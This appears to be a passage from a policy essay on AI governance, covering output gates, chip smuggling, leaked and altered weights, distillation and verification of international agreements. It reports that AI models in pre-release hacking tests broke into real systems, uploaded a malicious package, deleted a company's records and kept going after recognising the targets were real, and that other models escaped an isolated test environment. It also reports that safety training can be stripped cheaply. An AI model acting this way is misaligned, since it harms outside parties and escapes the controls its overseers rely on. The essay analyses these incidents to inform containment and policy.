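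A tax office that qualifies can therefore use these models without leaving a month of taxpayers' files with Anthropic. Customer-held logs would also keep the evidence of misuse with the tax office, which suits a government better than the original rule did. But the automated review system still has to scan the files, and Anthropic decides what it checks for.

### Four break-ins during testing

All of these safeguards act when somebody uses a finished product. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, the damage happened during the company's pre-release security tests.

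The models were playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which a hacker tries to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left all four environments connected. An outside company had built them. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's products, which is standard when measuring what a model can do.

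- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- A research model that Anthropic used only internally broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real. In most reruns it kept going.
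- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after it failed to find a way to abort its task.

Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to hide what they had done or pursued goals of their own. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is also investigating, with wide access to transcripts and staff, so outsiders will not have to rely on Anthropic's interpretation alone.

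A gate in the right place could probably have prevented these break-ins, but one in a foreign ministry could not, because the models weren't working for a foreign ministry. Anthropic later tested its safeguards on the records and found that Fable 5's hacking classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it had studied closely. The classifiers that stop dangerous actions by Anthropic's coding agent would have blocked two of them.

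The search for the incidents also shows why error rates matter. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth case because the set left out some test runs with internet access. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of a connection. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. People would have needed 460,000 hours to read the flagged transcripts at three minutes each.

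### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, and the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public.

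The two companies told the US government about the findings, restricted access to them and are withholding their methods. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a simplified version of a common cipher. Those attacks didn't affect any system in use, so publishing them was much less risky.

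Unlike the break-ins, the December findings have caused no reported damage, but they show that a model can produce dangerous knowledge before anybody decides whether to release the model. Once a researcher in the laboratory has read the result, an output gate elsewhere cannot contain it. The danger now depends on how well two companies keep the findings secret and whether somebody else discovers the same weaknesses. A state that controls only which models reach its market has no influence over either. The US government heard first because the companies chose to tell it.

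The findings also affect gates, because a permission check is exact only if nobody can forge the signatures it relies on. The companies haven't said which algorithms are affected, so a government that builds a gate now should use the post-quantum standards from the start. Das's draft allows this because it doesn't prescribe a single cryptographic method. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

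Both companies are also strengthening the safeguards on their internal models to keep them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Gates on a developer's own staff are unusual, and these two companies are adding them voluntarily.

### Which laws reach internal use

Most AI law starts to apply when a model reaches customers. China's registration rules apply to services for the public. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but it isn't clear that an accidental internet connection counts as one.

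For the largest models, some of the Act's requirements apply before release. The duty to notify the Commission can begin during training, and the code of practice calls for risk assessment throughout a model's development. But most of the Act would not apply to a model that its developer uses only for its own research and never offers in the EU.

California goes further with a law that took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments. The law defines "catastrophic" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the four break-ins were probably well below those thresholds.

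Export controls can apply within a developer's own company, as the June order did by including Anthropic's foreign employees. But that order restricted who could use the models, so an American employee could still have run the same badly configured test. The American review framework also limits staff access, but those limits are formally voluntary and apply only during the review.

General law applies whether or not a model is on sale. Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, but prosecutors usually have to prove intent, which would be difficult if the developer believed its test was sealed. The company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted could more easily sue for negligence. A lawsuit might pay for the damage and make developers more careful, but it comes after the harm.

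### Putting the gate around the test

Supporters of gates can reply that gates needn't be limited to finished products. A laboratory could place one on every outside connection during testing. In the four incidents, the gate would only have had to check whether each connection was permitted. A rule allowing the test machines to connect only to a short list of addresses would have stopped Mythos 5 before it reached PyPI, without anybody having to decide whether a package was malicious. Anthropic agrees that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

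The rule would have to be enforced by equipment the model can't alter, since stating it in the instructions wasn't enough. Someone other than the team running the test should control the list and try to connect to a forbidden address before each run. Contractors would have to meet the same requirements, because one contractor built all four faulty environments. Anthropic has since set conditions that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models that lack safeguards against hacking, and its new monitors can block an action while a test is running.

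Isolation can fail against a model that is good at escaping. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that several OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment in July. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, and OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A gate around such a test has to withstand the ability the test measures. Physical isolation, with no cable to the outside, is safer than software isolation, but it makes the work slower and more expensive.

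Some tests also need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions as well in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. A list of permitted addresses can limit the damage, but if the list includes any site that accepts uploads, the gate again has to screen what the model uploads.

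A gate on network connections wouldn't have contained the cryptographic findings either, because the researchers were supposed to read the results. Keeping those findings secret requires the methods of a weapons laboratory, such as vetted staff and separate rooms, and perhaps a duty to report certain discoveries to the government. Only the state where the AI laboratory is located can readily impose these measures. Another government could ask for proof of sealed testing before it lets a model into its market, but the tests would already be over.

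## How each kind of control is evaded

When a government denies a company or person access to AI, they can often still get it by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, copying or altering a model's weights, or opening an account under a false location. These routes differ in cost, in the traces they leave, and in how much control remains after some people have used them.

### Smuggled chips

The best-documented evasion is the smuggling of Nvidia's advanced chips into China, where the United States has restricted their sale since October 2022. On 8 December 2026, American prosecutors charged a Chinese executive with helping Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, send such chips to China. Some allegedly went to a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. The executive faces up to 30 years in prison, and prosecutors call him a fugitive (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed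 ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*).

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) adds him to a case that began in March against several people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* values the servers in the March case at $2.5 billion and reports another indictment over Supermicro servers a week later. The co-founder is awaiting trial, so these are still allegations. Supermicro is not a defendant.

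Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a likely range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total compute and more than the combined minimum of 600,000 that the EU requires of its seven planned gigafactories at full size.

Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. It first added up the publicly alleged cases, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and discounted them for false allegations and for chips that never arrived. It then assumed that journalists and the authorities had noticed about a quarter of the trade, which gave about 530,000, though the true share could be a tenth or four-fifths. The second method, based on the number of dealers in China and their usual sales, gave about 700,000. It is reassuring that the two results roughly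 agree, but two alleged schemes, involving Supermicro servers and Megaspeed, make up nine-tenths of the documented total, so the first result would change a lot if either allegation proved wrong.

Smuggling is fairly easy to detect afterwards because servers are bulky goods that pass through customs. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group in Washington, found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes, at about $30,000 each. It says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Devices that report a chip's location, discussed in the next section, might catch more smuggling earlier.

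Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which a well-funded AI company can afford. Even so, the controls have kept China short of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute, including smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so China's own industry can't fill the gap soon. The US has also relaxed some of the rules. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case (BIS 2026).

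### Renting chips abroad

A border control has no effect on a chip that never crosses the border. A Chinese company that buys chips in Malaysia needs an American licence, because the requirement applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they take delivery (CM Trade Law, 2026). But a company that rents the same chips takes no delivery and receives only the results of its calculations.

The Commerce Department's 2009 and 2014 opinions on remote access also covered rented computing capacity, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, so renting was generally legal. Congressman Josh Gottheimer, who introduced a bill on the subject in June 2026, described the practice as "simply renting what they can't buy" (quoted in IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026).

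Since 19 November 2026, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world has needed a licence if they know that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the speeds assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need more than a year to train a model that reaches the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

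Small Chinese customers can therefore keep renting, but a company that wants to train a large model will find it harder. The threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked ones, so it does not cap what one customer can rent in total. Data centres that were already above it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January and may still change the rule.

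Enforcement will depend on how well data centres know their customers. Megaspeed, for example, is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*).

A rule against smuggling also makes it harder for governments that have smuggled nothing to own advanced chips, and easier for them to rely on American cloud companies. Citing the risk of diversion, BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but generally exempts American customers if the seller reports the transaction. A Brazilian ministry that wants to own its machines needs the US government's permission, while Amazon or Microsoft can bring the same chips to São Paulo without it.

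Renting also limits what a state gains from owning chips. The state can decide who uses its own machines, but not how much AI its residents use. If India refuses a startup time on its subsidised pool, for example, the startup can rent chips in another country for a few euros an hour each.

### Copied weights

Inspectors can count chips in a warehouse but not copies of a model's weights, because a thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, and anyone who receives the copy can make another.

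In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum, and Meta never regained control of them. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. A government that persuades a developer to put a closed model in a local data centre creates another place from which the weights could leak, which helps explain why developers prefer to keep them encrypted.

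No developer appears to have reported the theft of a leading closed model's weights, though a victim might not notice the theft or might not disclose it. A rival state would have a strong motive to try, because stealing the weights would give it the model without paying for the expensive training run.

Whether the theft of a model's weights is detected depends partly on the size of the file. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it at one gigabit a second takes a little over two hours. In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If such a limit cut the speed to a hundredth, the copy would take more than nine days, giving security staff time to notice. Anthropic also said at the time that its new protections were not designed to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

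American law has moved away from controlling weights themselves. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created an export control on certain closed weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the framework. The November 2026 rule repealed the control. The Commerce Department could still try to block a transfer with a private letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

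If a model's weights leak, a government trying to keep a dangerous model away from criminals fails almost completely, because it can't get any of the copies back. The leak doesn't hurt a ministry that holds the weights so that it can keep using the model, since its own copy still works.

### Altered weights

Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests mainly in the last stages of training, which change its behaviour without erasing what it learned before. Anyone with the weights can reverse that change by training the model further, or run it without the filters that a company like Anthropic puts around its own service. Gnani used the same kind of further training to teach an Nvidia model Indian languages, so a licence that allows useful changes can't technically prevent harmful ones.

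Safety training is cheap to reverse. In 2024 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, reported removing it from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters in 30 minutes on a single chip, which costs €1.25 at a rate of €2.50 an hour.

The consequences depend on how capable the model is. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "high" risk level. OpenAI took this as a reason to publish. The argument was reasonable for that model, but it gets weaker as open-weight models improve. An altered copy of a model as good at hacking as Claude Fable 5 would be much more dangerous.

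Some open-weight models need little alteration before they comply with malicious requests. In September 2025 the US government's CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

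The most promising defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Britain's AI Security Institute and the research group EleutherAI did this in 2025 with 6.9-billion-parameter models, removing text that could help someone make biological weapons. The models resisted further training on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and the method is hard to apply to hacking because it uses much the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

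### False locations, resold accounts and distillation

A developer that keeps its weights secret still has to decide whom to serve, and some customers lie about who or where they are. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Resellers supplied access, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

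Anthropic says the companies wanted the answers for distillation, which means using them to train their own models. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that several American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on 8 September, and that Anthropic has attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories.

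The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported on the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by the time of publication. A former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime told the newspaper that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". In September, China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

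The ministry also said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. It is right about this, and Anthropic itself calls the technique legitimate when a company applies it to its own models. The false accounts are harder to defend, but the public evidence for them comes mostly from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

Distillation is cheap compared with training. If each of the 28 million responses had 1,000 tokens, they would cost $700,000 at $25 per million tokens. Those 28 billion tokens equal about 0.2 per cent of the text used to train the Swiss model Apertus, too few to replace ordinary training. They can improve an existing model, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

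Developers can detect large campaigns by looking for similar requests across many accounts. Closing the accounts prevents further copying, but the company that collected the answers keeps them. Anthropic warns that models trained on these answers are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The size of the 2026 campaigns suggests that leading developers could not yet block distillation, although they do so in the Chokepoint World that Winter-Levy and colleagues describe.

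### Italy's block and later ones

The most useful early evidence on ordinary users comes from Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT in April 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the block in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). Using the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, they compared Italians with users in other European countries before and after the block began. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

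Kreitmeir and Raschky then looked at daily Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed the same pattern before the block. Use of tools for getting around censorship rose significantly in Italy.

The drop of one half is probably an overestimate, since ChatGPT was only four months old. In a later paper with more than 36,000 GitHub users, the same economists found mixed effects. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The finding on circumvention is more relevant to a national gate, because it shows that many people looked for a way around the block within days.

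OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia. In 2024 Honglin Bao, Mengyi Sun and Misha Teplitskiy trained a program to recognise ChatGPT's style in scientific abstracts. They estimated that scientists had used it in about 12.6 per cent of new preprints by August 2023, and that use was 7.7 per cent higher in countries without legal access. The block clearly didn't prevent use. It probably didn't cause the higher rate, since scientists in those countries may simply need more help with English.

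People with less to gain may not make the effort to evade a control. When Britain began to require age checks for pornography in July 2025, many users turned to VPN apps, which make them appear to be in another country. The regulator Ofcom found that daily users of these apps rose from about 650,000 to a peak of more than 1.4 million in August, or about one adult in forty, then fell to around 900,000 by November.

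### Switching to a model without a gate

Someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model does not depend on smugglers, data centres or account resellers, all of which are businesses that the authorities can find and punish. The user needs no account, pays nothing for the weights and, after the download, sends nothing over the internet. No national gate can hold the model's answer, because it is produced on the user's own computer.

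For this reason, open weights limit a national gate more than any other form of evasion does. The user also gives up little, because the best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones. The largest open-weight models need a server, but many companies rent out access to them. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a single gaming computer matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

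A government could ban open weights and order websites to remove them, but it could not find the copies already on private computers without searching those computers. A broad ban would also hurt the ministries that keep a downloaded model in case a foreign supplier cuts them off. Strict controls on closed models could push the people regulators most want to watch towards models that nobody monitors.

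### Willing offices and whole populations

A gate is still useful to the tax office because the office controls how its decisions are sent out. If an official secretly drafts a decision with an unapproved chatbot at home, the letter still has to pass the gate before it reaches the taxpayer.

The official could still leak the taxpayer's file by pasting it into that chatbot, and this kind of evasion is common. In a Microsoft survey from October 2025, 71 per cent of British employees said they had used AI tools at work that their employer had not approved. Microsoft sells AI tools to employers, so it has an interest in the finding. An office can reduce the problem by giving staff an approved model that is good enough for their work, restricting what their computers send out, and disciplining people who break the rules.

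A gate for a whole population has none of these advantages. The state would have to control millions of private computers and phones, whose owners never agreed to the gate and gain nothing from it. It could control a few exits that everyone uses, such as banks and public registries. A false invoice written with an ungated model, for instance, has no effect until somebody pays it, but advice, malware and instructions for making a weapon can be used without passing through such an exit.

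### Four kinds of adversary

| Adversary | Control over chips | Control over weights | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Rarely affected, since few people need a data centre | Can download open weights, but can't realistically steal closed ones | Can get round a block, though many won't bother |
| Company | Can rent abroad, though large users now face the American rule | Can use and alter open weights, usually legally | Usually complies, because it can lose licences and customers; some AI developers may distil |
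| Criminal group | Needs few chips and can rent them | Can download open weights and remove the safeguards | Can use false accounts or an ungated model |
| State | Can smuggle on a large scale and make its own chips | The likeliest thief of closed weights | Can use front companies, distil, or build its own model |

Release controls work best on established companies. A bank won't risk losing its banking licence by using a forbidden chatbot, and an auditor can check which models it uses. Because only states and large AI developers need hundreds of thousands of chips, chip controls work best against them and are nearly useless against a fraudster who needs one chip.

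Some criminals and hostile states still use closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Three months later it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same agent against about 30 targets. Both presumably chose a closed model because it was better, which allowed Anthropic to detect them and close their accounts. A developer can stop attackers this way only while its model is clearly better than the ones they can download.

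The tax office's most likely adversary is a fraudster claiming a refund for a van that doesn't exist. Any recent model can write a convincing invoice, and the fraudster can run the model on a rented chip or a good home computer. The office would do better to check the van's registration than to try to identify the model that wrote the claim.

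## What each strategy means for international agreements

A tax office can defend itself against a fraudster with a downloaded model, but stopping a laboratory abroad from building something more dangerous requires agreements between governments. Whether a strategy helps with such agreements depends on whether states can check each other's compliance, how many of them have to sign, and whether the strategy makes rival governments more or less afraid of each other.

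### Three inspections or seven

Checks between rivals always leave some doubt. In the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, as War on the Rocks recounts in an essay on AI limits. Inspections were needed because seismology couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also use their visits to spy. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a technical expert's judgment. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspections.

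In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. An example with invented numbers shows why this depends on inspections. Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 3 points, an open race at 1, and racing secretly while the other holds back at 4. If the other side detects cheating with probability p, and detection restarts the open race, cheating is worth 4 − 3p on average. That is less than the 3 points from mutual restraint when p is above one-third.

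If a secret lead is worth 10 points and p is the chance of getting caught, cheating is worth 10 − 9p, and p has to be above 78 per cent to deter it. The more decisive a government expects an AI lead to be, the better the inspections need to be. Trust matters less, and Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without it if the two sides agreed on warning signs and enforceable brakes.

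### Counting chips

Compute is the easiest of the three to check. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register chips at the factory and record each sale. A large data centre is also hard to hide, because it draws as much power as a small city and its cooling equipment is visible in satellite images.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1 per cent of the chips on a site's list were missing, checking 300 at random would reveal at least one missing chip 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). In a gigafactory with 100,000 chips, 1 per cent is 1,000 chips, which would need about 290 days of training to reach the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk.

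*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty based on this idea. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At the speeds assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach that limit. Training the Swiss model Apertus took six times that limit, so the ban would cover much more than the next frontier model.

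A fixed compute limit also goes out of date. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, lists better algorithms, distillation and heavier use of compute at inference as reasons a training threshold may become obsolete. If better methods halved the necessary compute every year, then after three years a training run just under the limit would produce a model that takes 8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train today. The signatories would have to keep lowering the limit and negotiate each change.

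### Where a chip is and what it is doing

A location check limits how far away a chip can be by timing its reply to a server in a known place. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with its secret key. Light in glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets the reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

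A slow answer proves little, because a busy network can also cause a delay. The check therefore needs servers near every large data centre. It also fails if a smuggler extracts the key and answers from another machine. The attack on Intel and AMD processors in 2025 showed that people with physical access can sometimes get such keys.

The technology for checking chips' locations is partly ready. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional location software for its customers, and a bill in Congress would require location checks on exported chips. But checks that reassure the American government can alarm the Chinese government. In July 2025, after American politicians called for such tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had back doors.

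Checking what a chip calculates is harder. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save snapshots of a model during training. Inspectors would pick some at random, repeat the training from one snapshot to the next on machines they trust, and compare the results. A developer that had hidden a larger run would have to account for the missing chip-hours. The inspectors would also have to do this without learning the weights, or the visit would become the kind of espionage that both sides feared in 1963.

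No government has done this at full scale. IFP, the Institute for Progress in Washington, recommends building test facilities for the hardware, offering prizes and coordinating the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring other countries' compute without their help. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, is more confident that states can verify rules on AI development, and points to a research field that began in 2020 and now has pilot projects. The two positions are compatible, because the methods are plausible but a government that signed a limit today would have to rely mostly on spying, counting chips and measuring electricity use.

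### More clusters, more signatures

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI data-centre capacity, which the two countries control. The remaining capacity still matters because a small share of the world's chips is enough to break a training limit. At the same assumed speed, a gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁴ calculations in about seven hours, and the machine that Abu Dhabi is supplying to India would reach it in less than four days.

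Each country that builds such a cluster therefore becomes another country that has to sign the treaty. Most national projects are small, but if all 67 governments in CNAS's count wanted to check each other directly, they would need 2,211 bilateral inspection agreements (67 × 66 / 2). An international inspectorate would reduce that to 67, one for each government, though the governments would first have to agree on who runs it.

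This is awkward for supporters of owning chips, because a cluster built to run a tax office during a foreign cut-off doesn't threaten anyone but looks from outside much like one built to train a rival model. Its owner could help by declaring the site and accepting inspections from the start. The EU could fairly easily require this in its gigafactory contracts, because the consortia already have to accept a public board.

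Fear of the other side's lead is more dangerous than the number of clusters. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that adversaries may take extreme preventive action against the United States if they see American AI as a severe enough threat, even if that threat is technically impossible. They suggest that the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Limits on compute could help show this if they bind both sides, but export controls bind only the buyer, and China sees them as an attempt to keep it behind.

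### Weights nobody can count

An agreement on weights is much harder to verify. An inspector can compare a model's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, with the one its owner declared. If the two match, that server holds the approved version, but there could still be another copy on a hard drive elsewhere.

Open publication is easy to see because publishers want people to download the file. States could therefore agree to stop publishing the weights of models above some level of danger, and they would quickly notice if someone broke the rule. But they could not undo the breach, so a single country that refused to sign could defeat the agreement. A compute limit, by contrast, can still work after a small violation if other states find it and respond in time.

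China, whose companies publish the strongest open-weight models, would have to agree first. It has reasons to refuse. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing using open-source AI to win over the rest of the world. A free model that nobody can switch off appeals to governments that saw the June suspension.

Open weights may also ease some rivalries. A country that can download a model nearly as good as the best ones has less reason to fear the country that made it, and less reason to build a frontier laboratory of its own. This effect lasts only while open models stay close to the best ones, and every hostile government and criminal group can download the same file.

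### What foreign governments can see of a release

An AI model's launch is public, as are its price, the countries where it is available and usually some test results. Agreements about releases can therefore start with facts that every party already has. Two governments could make the first agreement, and it would still be useful if others joined later.

In Das's design, an output gate can issue a signed receipt recording which act it allowed or refused, under which version of the rules, and whether the act took effect. The receipt can stay encrypted, with only selected facts visible to an auditor. A foreign auditor could thus confirm, without seeing any taxpayer's name, that an Indian office had checked every letter that passed through its gate, but could not rule out that other letters had bypassed it.

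Much more stays hidden, because a developer's internal use of AI involves no launch to inspect and armies don't publish their use of it. Even where the law requires a report, the regulator may not get one. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a code repository, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal to the EU's AI Office. The article attributes this partly to uncertainty about what the law requires.

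Most proposals to make developers' internal use of AI more transparent would inform only the developer's own government. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants developers to file confidential quarterly disclosures with the federal government on how far they have automated AI research, and to report important changes within four business days. California's law also relies on company disclosures. It lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the means to check their claims (GovAI, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). A European or Chinese official would learn little from either arrangement unless the United States shared the results.

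Independent auditors could share some of this information across borders. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a scale of audits, from time-limited reviews to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. A buyer might accept an audit at the lower end of the scale, but rival governments would need one near the top. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

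*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) proposes constraints on both development and deployment that states can verify, report and independently audit. The proposal's main advantage is that it covers both, since a rule about launches alone would have missed the break-ins during testing. Covering development also makes the proposal difficult to carry out, because auditors can check a launch with the developer's cooperation but would have to check development inside the data centre, where the tools are least ready.

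### Approved in Washington, served from Abu Dhabi, used in Delhi

Suppose an American company's model passes a review in Washington. The company runs it on chips in Abu Dhabi, and a tax office in Delhi uses it to draft refund decision letters. Washington controls the model's release and the licences for the chips. Abu Dhabi controls the building and its electricity. Delhi decides whether its officials may use the model and uses its own gate to control whether each letter is sent.

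Any of the three governments can therefore already stop the service. They could still agree on whether one government's approval of the model should count for the others. Suppose each government's testers approve 10 per cent of dangerous models and reject 5 per cent of harmless ones, and that each government's mistakes are independent of the others'.

| Rule | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a harmless model fails |
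|---|---|---|
| Washington's approval counts for all three | 10% | 5% |
| Approval by any one of the three is enough | 27% | 0.01% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 14% |
| Two of the three must approve | 2.8% | 0.7% |

If approval from any one state allows release in all of them, a developer that fails one state's test can try another's, so the weakest tester sets the standard. If each state has a veto, released models are much safer, but one harmless model in seven stays off the market. Requiring approval from two states out of three does well on both measures. In practice, the testers would share methods and make some of the same mistakes, so adding more of them would help less than if their mistakes were independent.

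Three 30-day reviews would also take 90 days if each government waited for the previous one to finish. That is longer than closed models' lead when Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, so Delhi might have received the approved model after an equally good one was free to download. Simultaneous reviews would take about 30 days, but the developer would have to give three governments early access to a model that one of them may consider a weapon.

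Recognition also depends on the governments testing for the same thing. The American review tests for hacking ability, but it doesn't test whether the model treats a Dalit shopkeeper's claim fairly or answers in Telugu, so India would have to test for that itself. India also can't read the American framework, so it can't tell whether developers may show their models to Indian testers.

Europe's aviation regulator largely relied on the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. After two crashes killed 346 people, it grounded the aircraft, did its own review, and let it fly again in January 2021, about two months after the Americans did. It could do this because it had kept its own engineers and the right to suspend the approval, and India would need both in an agreement with Washington to recognize American approvals.

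The three governments could also share control over individual outputs. Das allows a gate to require authorisation from several parties, for example the infrastructure provider and a public authority. If Delhi's refund letters needed signatures from all three capitals, and each signing system worked 99.9 per cent of the time, the gate would be closed for about 26 hours a year. If any two signatures were enough, it would be closed for under two minutes a year, assuming the systems failed independently.

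Requiring a joint signature on every letter would give the United States a say over an Indian taxpayer's refund, which would undermine India's sovereignty. It makes more sense for the parties to sign the rules once and let India apply them. They could still require joint signatures for the few acts that affect all of them, such as moving the weights to another data centre. If the United States withdrew its approval while the other two parties kept theirs, the gate might still open, but the American company would have to obey American law.

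### From New Delhi to Shenzhen

Governments are far from agreeing to joint signatures. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary initiatives. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI. The summit set no limits and assigned no one to check compliance.

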